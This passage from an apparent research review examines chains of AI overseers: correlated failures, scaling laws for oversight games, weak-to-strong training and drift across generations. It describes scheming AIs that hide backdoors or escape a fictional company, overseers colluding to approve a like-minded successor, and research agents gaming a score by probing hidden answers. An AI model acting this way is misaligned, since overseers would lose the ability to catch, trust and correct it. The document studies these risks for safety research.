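| Judging isn't much easier than doing | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly | All except Scientist AI | |

The three cheapest methods, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share almost all their weaknesses. Developers already rely heavily on such methods, so five overseers from five companies may all have had the same kind of training. Early scheming could then defeat that training in all five.

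Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each makes up for most of the other's weaknesses. Poor generalization from training would remain a problem for both, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions, but they are expensive enough that companies may not use them.

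Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they based the table on reasoned judgements, not experiments. Some entries are shaky. For instance, Dung and Mai list iterated amplification as safe from early scheming and collusion, but write elsewhere that it may be prone to both. Two methods that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. The table is more useful for choosing which methods to combine than for estimating how safe the combination would be.

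### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to use a group of weak overseers without counting votes. Their system, Calibrated Collective Oversight, works like this:

1. A strong AI proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. The options always include a safe default, such as doing nothing.
2. Each overseer gives every option a score for whatever it watches, such as honesty or security.
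3. For each action, the system measures how far each overseer's score differs from the score that overseer gave the default. The sum of these differences is the action's penalty.
4. The system chooses the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ is the level of caution.
5. Afterwards, the system learns whether the action did harm, and adjusts λ.

Suppose an action has a usefulness of 9 and the default has a usefulness of 4. Three overseers score the default 1, 2 and 1, and the action 4, 2 and 3, so the penalty is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. If λ is 0.5, the action is worth 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 and the system takes it. If λ is 1.2, the action is worth 3 and the system takes the default instead.

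The rule for adjusting λ is:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that people will accept, η sets the size of the adjustments, and the loss runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst harm. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one fully harmful one, so the rate of harm settles at no more than about one in twenty.

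Overman and Bayati prove that after *T* decisions the average loss is at most:

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*

λ₀ is the starting level of caution, and λ̄ is the level at which the system always chooses the default. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 3 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11/*T*, or one percentage point after 1,100 decisions. Remarkably, the proof doesn't require the overseers to be independent or even accurate, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

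It does need four other things. The default must never cause harm, the system must find out how much harm each action did, there must be finitely many possible situations and actions, and every action other than the default must receive some penalty. The last condition fails if the overseers share a flaw so completely that each gives a harmful action exactly the score it gave the default. The penalty is then zero, and no level of caution will block the action. If they score the two only slightly differently, the guarantee still holds, but λ may have to be so high that the system also rejects nearly every useful action.

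Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to put a security hole in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the fixes, and each copy saw only a few of the project's files. With a target of 5%, the system chose a sabotaged fix 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% when it always took the most thorough fix.

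The system also lost most of its usefulness. It solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it always took the default and 29.0% when it always took the most thorough fix. It stayed close to its targets even with only one overseer, so its safety came mainly from finding out afterwards which fixes were sabotaged and depended little on the number of overseers.

A base AI has to work without that feedback. If it approves a scheming successor, people may see no harm for years and then see too much of it. Overman and Bayati extend their proof to delayed feedback, but the guarantee weakens as the delay grows, and they say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method could help a developer get routine work out of an AI it doesn't trust, but the developer couldn't use it to decide whether to let that AI approve the next one.

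### What real diversity would take

Buying models from different companies isn't enough. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's study all came from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the most alike. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, compared with 0.40 between three Gemini models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests this is probably because companies train on much of the same public internet, use similar human feedback and build similar kinds of network. Changing only the kind of network may not help much either, according to a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues.

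Mixing strong and weak models can work better than using strong ones alone. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On a set of safety questions, the mixed group's majority was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the six leading models alone. But on the general questions, the mixed group did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.5 alone, because the weak models added more errors.

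A developer could also give its overseers different evidence. One might read the successor's code, another might examine its internal activity and a third might test its behaviour, so that fooling one wouldn't automatically fool the rest. If the overseers should also differ in their training, the developer would probably need AIs built from separate data by separate methods, which is expensive. It might also have to let a rival's model inspect its unreleased model.

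People are the most obviously different members to add to a group of AIs. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine AIs are worth. This estimate is biased in people's favor because Kohli treated them as interchangeable and defined the right answer as whatever most people chose, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

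In a group of people and AIs, it matters more whether the people make the same errors as the AIs. They may, because AIs trained on human approval tend to keep the faults that people miss. Human votes would then be least independent on the fuzzy questions where the group needs them most. People are still worth including because they are unlikely to join a conspiracy among AIs and can insist on an experiment when an argument sounds too smooth. They will contribute more by checking claims against the world than by adding a sixth vote on the same report.

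### When every overseer approves

Suppose people are 70% sure that a successor has no back door of a particular kind, and then five overseers examine it and all approve. If all five ignore back doors of that kind, they would have approved the successor whether or not it had one, so people should still be only 70% sure. As with the ten papers that shared a theory, adding more approvals from overseers that ignore the same thing wouldn't help.

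Scheming makes this problem worse, because the measured correlations come from ordinary questions, on which overseers err by accident. A group of schemers could make different mistakes on every test and then agree to approve a successor that shares their goals. Low correlation on tests is therefore only weak evidence that the overseers won't collude, even though it is good evidence that they don't share the same gaps in knowledge.

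Even when the overseers agree, it makes sense to check further. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that estimates when a panel's members are likely to be wrong together, and sends the riskiest approvals to be checked against outside sources. A developer could do something similar by planting known flaws in practice successors and seeing which flaws every overseer misses. It could then add an overseer that catches those flaws, or have people check for them. This test would not show whether the overseers also miss kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to plant.

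## Choosing how large each step should be

After choosing a base AI, developers have to decide how much more capable its successor should be. A large step may leave the overseer outmatched. Small steps keep each capability gap narrow, but the chain then needs more links to reach the same top AI, and every link can fail. Clymer's argument that small steps bring small changes is a reason to keep steps small, but it doesn't account for the added risk of failure from the extra links.

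### Oversight as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this trade-off. The paper studies *nested scalable oversight*, the formal version of the chain, in which each AI that passes oversight becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one. It models each link as a game in which an attacker tries to get past a usually less capable overseer.

They rate the players with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. If the overseer has rating *E*₁ and the attacker has rating *E*₂, the overseer wins with probability:

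1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its attacker wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

Each AI has a general rating and a separate rating for its skill at a particular game. For the general rating, Engels and colleagues use scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They assume that skill at a game changes in three stages as general ability increases. Below some level, an AI can't play at all, so a little more general ability makes no difference. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the AI plays as well as anyone can, and then it levels off.

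Engels and colleagues checked this by having language models write programs to play a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so an AI that has found this strategy gains nothing from being cleverer. The results roughly followed the three stages, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

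The slope of the middle stage matters most for a chain. If an overseer's slope is 2, 100 extra points of general ability add 200 points to its skill at the game. Overseers and attackers can have different slopes, so as AIs become more capable, the overseers' skill may grow faster or slower than the attackers'.

To model a chain, Engels and colleagues divide the difference in general rating between the base AI and the top AI into *n* equal steps. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every link, so they multiply the probabilities:

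*P*(chain succeeds) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues then had up to 14 language models play four games that resemble oversight. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing the others. In Debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, an attacker hides a flaw in a program and an overseer tries to spot it. In Wargames, one AI tries to escape from a fictional company and another tries to stop it, while a third narrates events and decides who won.

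They used the results to estimate how often a chain would succeed if the top AI were 400 points above the base AI and developers chose the best number of links:

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Attackers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher success rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win. Success rates are generally even lower for wider capability gaps.

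In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better than less capable ones, while more capable attackers did hardly any better. Overseers still have their lowest success rate in Wargames, so improving faster with capability isn't enough if they start too far behind.

In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because they were more likely to write a back door that worked. The overseer was about as likely to catch a working back door whoever had written it.

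### When more links help

If both slopes are 1, every link is equally likely to hold and the product simplifies. Let *G* be the gap in general rating between the base AI and the top AI. Let *D* be how far the top AI's rating as an attacker exceeds the base AI's rating as an overseer. The chain succeeds with probability:

(1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400))^(−*n*)

The difference *G* − *D* is the overseer's advantage over an attacker of the same general ability. As an example with invented numbers, suppose *G* is 800 and *D* is 400, so the overseer has a 400-point advantage over its equals. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

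| Links | Size of each step | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 267 | 68% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 160 | 80% | 32.6% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27.0% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9.3% |

Four links are best. With fewer, each overseer faces an attacker too strong for it. Adding more makes each link only slightly safer, because an overseer loses one time in eleven even to an attacker of equal strength. A chain of twenty small steps is therefore hardly better than one large step.

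If the overseers had a much larger advantage, the best number of links would approach *G* × ln(10)/400, or about one link for every 174 points. Engels and colleagues prove this for slopes of 1. They also prove that a single step is best when the overseer has no advantage over its equals, and their numerical results suggest the same when the attacker has the advantage. For instance, if *G* and *D* are both 400, one link succeeds 9% of the time and two succeed 6%. In such a game, even the smallest step is no better than a coin toss, so adding links can't help.

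Developers should find out whether their overseers can reliably catch misbehavior by AIs as capable as themselves before deciding how many links to use. If the overseers can't, smaller steps won't make the chain reliable.

The best number of steps can also change with the total capability gap the chain must cover. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, more steps are better for wider gaps, because overseers gain on attackers as both become more capable. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but attackers eventually overtake overseers and a single step becomes best again. Engels and colleagues consider only equal steps, but unequal steps might do better when the overseers' advantage changes along the chain.

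### Allowing for an untrustworthy base AI

The calculation takes for granted that the base AI is trustworthy. If the probability of this is *q*, and an untrustworthy base AI counts as a failure, the chain succeeds with probability:

*q* × *P*(chain succeeds when the base AI is trustworthy)

This changes which base AI is the better choice. Suppose developers replace the base AI in the example with one rated 400 points higher. With the same top AI, *G* falls to 400 and *D* falls to 0. The best chain then has two links and succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 33% for the weaker base AI.

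But people may find the stronger AI harder to judge. If the weaker one is 90% likely to be trustworthy, its chain succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.333, or about 30%. The stronger one does better only if its own probability of being trustworthy is more than 0.30/0.577, or about 52%. (These figures, too, come from invented ratings.)

Both of the best chains take steps of 200 points, so the weaker base AI's chain needs two links to reach the level at which the stronger one starts. There is a 58% chance that both links hold. Developers who start with the stronger AI must judge it themselves instead of relying on those two links, so they should start there only if they would judge it better than the weaker overseers would.

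The stronger AI needs only a 52% chance of being trustworthy because the links are so unreliable. If each link held 99% of the time, the two extra links would add very little risk, and the stronger AI would need to be at least 88% likely to be trustworthy. Better oversight at each link therefore strengthens the case for starting with a weak AI that people can judge well.

### How realistic the estimates are

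Every attacker in these games is trying to win, so the estimates assume that every new AI is scheming. That is a reasonable worst case but not a forecast. Suppose instead that each new AI in the first example has an independent 10% chance of scheming, and that an AI that isn't scheming is always a good overseer. The four-link chain and the single jump would then each succeed 91% of the time. Small steps make each schemer easier to catch, but they also require three more AIs, any of which might scheme. If the chance of scheming were 50%, the four-link chain would succeed 60% of the time and the single jump 55%. The argument for many small steps is therefore strongest when scheming is common.

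The games also stop when the overseer wins. In a real chain, developers who catch a scheming AI still need a trustworthy overseer. They would have to retrain or replace the AI and test again, with the risk that a schemer eventually passes by luck.

#### Links that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the links succeed or fail independently. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, and they warn that links may depend on one another in ways that make errors better or worse. If four links each hold 76% of the time, the chain could succeed anywhere from 4% of the time, if no two links ever fail on the same occasion, to 76%, if they always fail together.

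Developers could still multiply the probabilities if they had a probability for each link that held regardless of what happened at earlier links. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use this approach for a person who checks an AI's claim over several rounds and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on accepting a false claim and on rejecting a true one, without assuming that the rounds are independent.

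This method has a trade-off similar to the one in a chain, because more checks catch more bad work but also reject more good work. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. A randomly chosen check finds the problem one time in 20, so 45 checks miss it about 10% of the time. But if the reviewer wrongly rejects a schedule in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 45 only 64% of the time.

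The schedule is easy to handle because someone can list its requirements and pick one at random. Developers don't have a comparable figure for a link in a chain of overseers, because nobody can list every way a successor might be untrustworthy.

#### Deception on request

Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive. An AI that developed hidden goals during training might be more persistent than one following instructions, or might have practiced deceiving its overseers. Engels and colleagues say that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this with many of the models because the developers keep them private. Telling a model to deceive also doesn't always work. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out.

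In Wargames, attackers of all capability levels also used much the same strategies, which may be why the more capable ones didn't win more. If a future AI found a strategy that none of these models tried, the flat line for attackers would be a poor guide to its chances of winning.

#### Games as a substitute for oversight

The games leave out much of what makes oversight hard. The back doors were often obvious to a person, but real attacks can be spread across several files. An AI that describes a clever escape in a story might not be able to carry it out. An overseer that called every program suspicious would never lose the back-door game as Engels and colleagues define it. In a real chain, an overseer that rejected every successor would be safe but useless.

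Players also know they have an opponent. Villagers know that one of them is the killer, and a judge in a debate knows that one side is wrong. A real overseer will mostly see good work and may stop looking for faults.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in that situation. They told participants that an AI was usually but not always right. In their first experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the people first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the other half when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

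In the second experiment, people checked the AI's long answers by searching online, and some also had the AI's advice on what to look for. With or without this advice, people became more confident in the AI's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier study in which people working with an AI did better than either alone. They found that much of this success may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the AI. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, so it will help less as AIs improve. These experiments involved people rather than AIs, but they cast doubt on using Debate or Mafia scores to predict how an overseer would treat a successor it expects to be good.

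#### Ratings beyond the range tested

The least and most capable models in the study were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the lines beyond the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers got past the weakest overseers only about half the time. The 10% estimate for a chain depends on attackers continuing to improve much faster than overseers at levels nobody tested.

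Engels and colleagues also assume that neither side's skill levels off. If overseers stopped improving, later overseers in a chain would be no better than earlier ones, so extra links would be pointless. If attackers levelled off first, a chain could do much better than the estimates suggest. Better AIs have appeared since Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments in early 2025, so someone could now test whether the lines stay straight.

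These percentages rest on too many doubtful assumptions for a developer to use any of them as the risk of a real chain. The finding that overseers need a clear advantage over their equals is more reliable, because in the calculation with equal slopes, a chain without that advantage does worse with every link, whatever the ratings are.

### Repeating the gamble

Developers may build a new chain each time they want a more capable AI. Suppose they do this at regular intervals of length *τ*, that each attempt has the same probability *p* of failing, and that a single failure means losing control permanently. Engels and colleagues give the probability of still having control after time *t* as:

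(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*)

The time until this probability falls to one half is:

*τ* × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*)

If developers build a chain every three months and each has a 1% chance of failing, control is more likely than not to last about 17 years. If the chance is 10%, that falls to about 20 months. In the example with the weaker base AI, even the best chain fails two times in three, so developers would probably lose control on the first attempt.

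For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators want nuclear reactors to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. At that rate, the same formula gives almost 7,000 years.

When *p* is small, doubling the time between attempts reduces the total risk about as much as halving the risk of each attempt. Developers might therefore reduce the total risk more by building fewer generations of AI than by improving the oversight of each.

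However, the formula assumes that people know *p*. Suppose they think a method is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to fail 20% of the time. The average risk is 10%, and the formula gives only a 12% chance of keeping control through 20 attempts. The true figure is about 51%, because there is a 50% chance that the method is perfectly safe. Each success is some evidence that the method works, but much weaker evidence if the next AI will be far more capable than the last, or if a failure could stay hidden for years.

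### What weak supervisors can teach strong AIs

The games measure whether an overseer can catch an attacker. An overseer may also have to train its successor, and experiments on weak-to-strong generalization show what can happen when the successor is more capable than the overseer.

In 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested this by training GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2. The training also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with its teacher, and the resulting model usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Encouraging confidence didn't work on data about which chatbot replies people prefer, which is closer to the judgements that a base AI would have to make. Training through a series of models of intermediate size gave promising early results.

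Researchers usually report how much of the gap between teacher and student the training closed:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score when trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

A result of 0 means the student did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on data about chat preferences, using a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and found methods that reached 0.97.

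This suggests developers might be able to take larger steps than the 2023 results implied. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full-scale training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, and think a better way of questioning it might help.

The copies of Opus could also see a score based on the correct answers, which a developer supervising a superhuman AI wouldn't have, and they could submit as many attempts as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On coding problems, some ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues later tried two of the methods on other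 kinds of problem. The best one worked on both maths and code, but the other failed on code.

#### Mistakes that a student inherits

A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a more accurate student. Li and Cai (2026) show this mathematically for a simplified kind of student in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. The student picks up only the teacher's errors that fit patterns it can learn. In one example, the teachers' average error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

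For example, suppose one teacher mislabels emails at random, while another makes fewer mistakes but always marks messages from one company as safe. A student may average out the random mistakes because they follow no rule it could learn, but it can easily learn to mark that company's messages as safe. A deliberate back door is also a consistent pattern, so a capable student could pick it up too.

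Li and Cai prove that developers can't always tell which teacher is better from unmarked examples, however many they have, because two situations can look identical but call for opposite choices. A limited number of correct answers can show which teacher is better, and a more complex student doesn't necessarily need more of them. Developers choosing a base AI could therefore have each candidate train a practice successor, then mark the successors' answers instead of the candidates' own. The proofs cover students that learn in a linear way, so they may not apply fully to how language models are usually trained.

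Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks to see whether differences between teacher and student explain the gains. In their example, a student that is right 60% of the time learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and ends up right 75% of the time, which is possible if the two know different things. According to Li and Cai, the experiments confirmed that such differences matter in addition to accuracy. If a step is very small, the successor might therefore learn little from its overseer, if it already knows almost everything the overseer does.

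If a step is too large, the student may overfit to its teacher's mistakes. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found this overfitting in three families of language models on maths problems. Removing wrong answers helped less than one might expect, because it also removed many hard questions. A two-stage method that improved both the answers and the questions closed the whole performance gap for some models.

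More teaching can also make things worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which the student is strictly more capable than its teacher, and favours a moderate number of teacher labels over a large one. It cites large experiments with language models in which adding more labels eventually wiped out the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than its teacher. Developers would therefore need to choose how much each overseer teaches as well as how far ahead its student should be.

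#### A chain of chess students

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) compared a chain with a single large step. The chain started with a model of 0.6 billion parameters that solved only 6.9% of a set of chess puzzles. That model taught a larger one, which taught a still larger one, and so on up to one with 14 billion parameters.

They also trained a small program, the trust function, to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether each of its answers was right. The student then learned only from the answers that the program trusted most. Here is how many puzzles the largest model solved after each kind of training:

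| Training | All answers eligible | Only trusted answers |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the 0.6-billion model | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| One step from the 8-billion model | not reported | 46.1% |
| Chain from the 0.6-billion model | 39.1% | 48.2% |

The chain added about four percentage points with the filter and only one without it. The filter made a bigger difference than the extra links, adding six points even in a single step. A developer with limited time would probably do better to improve the checking at each link before adding more.

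The filtered chain also beat training on the same number of correct answers, which gave 40.0%. The main reason seems to be which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's answers with the official ones, the single-step result barely changed. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but this doesn't explain the gain for the largest model, which solved only 35.9% after training on equally easy puzzles chosen without the filter. A strong chess program rated some of the teacher's "wrong" moves above the official answers.

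That result is encouraging, but the chain relied on correct answers from outside. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess because it offered enough puzzles with known answers to train new filters and students over several links. Even 1,000 examples were enough to train a usable filter, but filters did worse when moved to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. People would have far fewer correct answers about whether successors are trustworthy than about chess, and a filter trained on other questions might not help.

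The experiment also measured skill, and no teacher tried to mislead its student. Claude Sonnet 5's training of an unfinished Opus 4.8 came closer to the real task because it aimed to improve the student's behaviour, but it had only one link and a tiny gap between teacher and student.

Developers could combine these approaches by running practice chains with one, two and four links on the same alignment task, holding back some correct answers to grade the final AI. They could plant a flaw in the base AI of some chains and see which step size removes it most often. If four links did better than one on ordinary mistakes but worse on the planted flaw, the best step size for making an AI capable would differ from the best one for keeping it trustworthy.

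## How trust degrades from one AI to the next

Trustworthiness can also decline gradually, without any link failing outright. This is usually compared to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. The message changes because each player hears only the previous player's version. If the third player mishears a word, the fourth will pass on the mistake even if they repeat exactly what they heard.

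A chain of AI overseers works the same way if each AI learns what a good successor looks like only from the AI before it. People might then compare the tenth AI with the ninth, find almost no difference, and overlook how far the tenth has moved from the first.

A chain can drift in at least four ways:

- Each link makes small random errors when it copies the one before.
- One AI leans slightly in some direction, and each successor leans further.
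- People choose successors with a test that never changes, so faults that the test misses build up.
- An AI picks up a trait from training data that contains no visible sign of it.

Random errors are the mildest of these because they partly cancel out. If ten links each add an error of size 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about √10, or 3.2. If all ten errors are in the same direction, the total is 10.

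### Drift with and without correction

In the simplest model of decay, each link preserves a fixed share of what matters, and nothing lost is recovered. If the share is 95%, about 60% survives ten links (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% survives fifty. To keep 90% after ten links, each link would have to preserve about 99%.

A later AI might instead notice what went wrong and repair it. Let *d*(*t*) be how far the AI after *t* links has moved from the base AI. Suppose each link removes a share *c* of the deviation it inherits and adds a new error *e*:

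*d*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *c*)·*d*(*t*) + *e*

When *c* is between 0 and 1, the deviation settles at *e*/*c*, where each link removes exactly as much as it adds. If *c* is zero, the deviation grows by *e* at every link. A negative *c* means that each AI exaggerates the deviation it inherits. Here are the results if *e* is 1 and the base AI starts with no deviation:

| Share corrected at each link (*c*) | After 5 links | After 10 links | After 20 links |
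|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| −0.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 |

Even weak correction eventually stops the drift, so a long chain depends mainly on whether *c* stays above zero. People who believe in a basin of good deference expect it to, at least for small deviations. But the AI making the corrections has drifted too. If it has come to see flattery as good manners, it won't remove flattery from its successor and may even add more.

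The model can allow for this by letting *c* shrink as the deviation grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* = 0.5 − 0.1*d*. An AI that hasn't drifted then corrects half of any deviation, and one that has drifted by 5 corrects nothing. If each link adds an error of 0.4, the deviation settles at 1 if the base AI's deviation is below 4, and grows without limit if it is above 4.

If each link adds an error of 1, the deviation never settles, even when the base AI starts perfect. It reaches 5.7 after ten links and 14.9 after thirteen. The first five links increase the deviation by 1, 0.6, 0.46, 0.39 and 0.38, so a developer watching them would probably conclude that the drift was levelling off. That conclusion would be dangerous, because the sixth link adds slightly more than the fifth and the increases keep growing after that.

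Experiments on language models can show how errors accumulate, but the ones below are weak evidence about *c* in a real chain, because no AI in them is trying to keep its successor trustworthy.

### Messages that change along the way

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) imitated the game most closely in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had language models translate short English documents into another language and back, 100 times in a row. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock and causing an explosion.

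The sum of money stayed almost the same, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. Someone who checked only whether the figure was still there would have missed the most important errors.

Mohamed and colleagues also broke the texts into separate claims and had another model check them against the original. On news articles, facts disappeared roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. Using two models in the same chain didn't reliably help. With French, the pair did slightly worse than either model alone. With Thai, it did better than the weaker model but worse than the stronger one. Stricter instructions and less random word choice reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

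Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied what the texts were drifting towards. They ran chains of 50 steps in which models rephrased a text, continued it or took inspiration from it. At each step, they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. They then fitted a straight line to predict each property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

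final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If someone keeps feeding the final text into another such chain, the value converges to *I*/(1 − *s*) whenever *s* is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor. The equation has the same form as the one for correction, with 1 − *s* in place of *c* and *I* in place of *e*.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property it tested. As texts passed along a chain of models, they moved towards a level that depended on the model, wherever they had started. This doesn't mean the models were correcting errors. Toxicity, for instance, quickly fell to almost zero, which is usually welcome but would be a serious fault in an overseer reporting another AI's threat. A chain's messages may therefore stabilise far from the original. Texts also moved more strongly towards the attractor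 when the models had more freedom, so asking an overseer for its overall impression may distort a message more than asking it to repeat specific findings.

In both studies, only the text changed, and the models stayed the same. The results therefore don't show whether an AI's values drift, but they are relevant to a standing chain, where every report about the top AI reaches people through all the AIs below it. Even if each AI in between were honest, the report could have basic facts wrong by the time it reached people.

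### Training on a predecessor's output

In a hand-over chain, the successor itself can change. In a research agenda on AIs that improve other AIs, Quintin Pope imagines an AI that cleans up its successor's training data by removing texts it considers factually implausible. This first AI is slightly biased against some group of people, so it tends to keep texts hostile to that group and discard favourable ones. The second AI then learns from more biased data and makes the third even more biased. The same could happen with any mild preference or belief.

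The mechanism is plausible, but experiments suggest it isn't what usually happens. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further). They gave each model one of seven traits, such as flattery, hopelessness or cynicism about human nature. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first model's output, another fresh copy on the second's, and so on. The traits mostly faded or stayed about the same, in some cases for 20 rounds.

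A trait counted as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth round or later. When the models wrote documents for one another, this happened in only 12 of 270 runs. When they answered questions, it was also rare and easy to disrupt. In one case, a superstitious optimism grew stronger when the first model learned from 24 examples but almost vanished when it learned from 26. Amplification also tended to ruin the models' writing, and the most optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

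Training on preferences gave a more worrying result. Roe and colleagues trained each model to favour its predecessor's answers over the original model's. When each round continued from the previous model, the traits grew under a wide range of settings. The answers usually stayed coherent, though the sentences became much shorter. When each round started from a fresh copy of the original model instead, the growth mostly stopped.

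When developers restart each link from the same model, the successor inherits from its predecessor only what the training data teaches it, and is otherwise the same as the original model. But each overseer in the chain is supposed to be more capable than the last, so developers can't restart from the same model forever. They could start each link from a new, more capable model, but that model would bring tendencies of its own.

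Those tendencies may explain an apparent conflict with theory. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that models steadily amplify their biases when they learn repeatedly from their own output. The proof concerns biases a model already has, whereas Roe and colleagues studied traits they had added. If every restart pulls a model back towards its original tendencies, an added trait would fade while an original bias would grow, so both results could be right.

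If a chain's base AI is honest only because its developers trained it to be, its honesty would be an added trait and could fade in the same way as the optimism.

### Refusals that disappear

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) reported a case in which harmless feedback made models much less safe. *Self-distillation* trains a model to answer as if it had been given some extra text, even when that text is absent. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next round.

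The researchers started with 20 harmful requests that the models handled safely, and added a cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither cue made the original models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but after each round of training, the models complied more often with harmful requests that were not in their training data. The table gives the share of 440 unsafe requests that two 14-billion-parameter models complied with. In each case, the model wrote its training answers with the cue present.

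| Training questions | Extra text | Qwen3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful requests | "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| 20 harmful requests | Comments from a simulated user | up to 64% | not tested |
| Selected harmless requests | "Excellent" | 83% | 70% |

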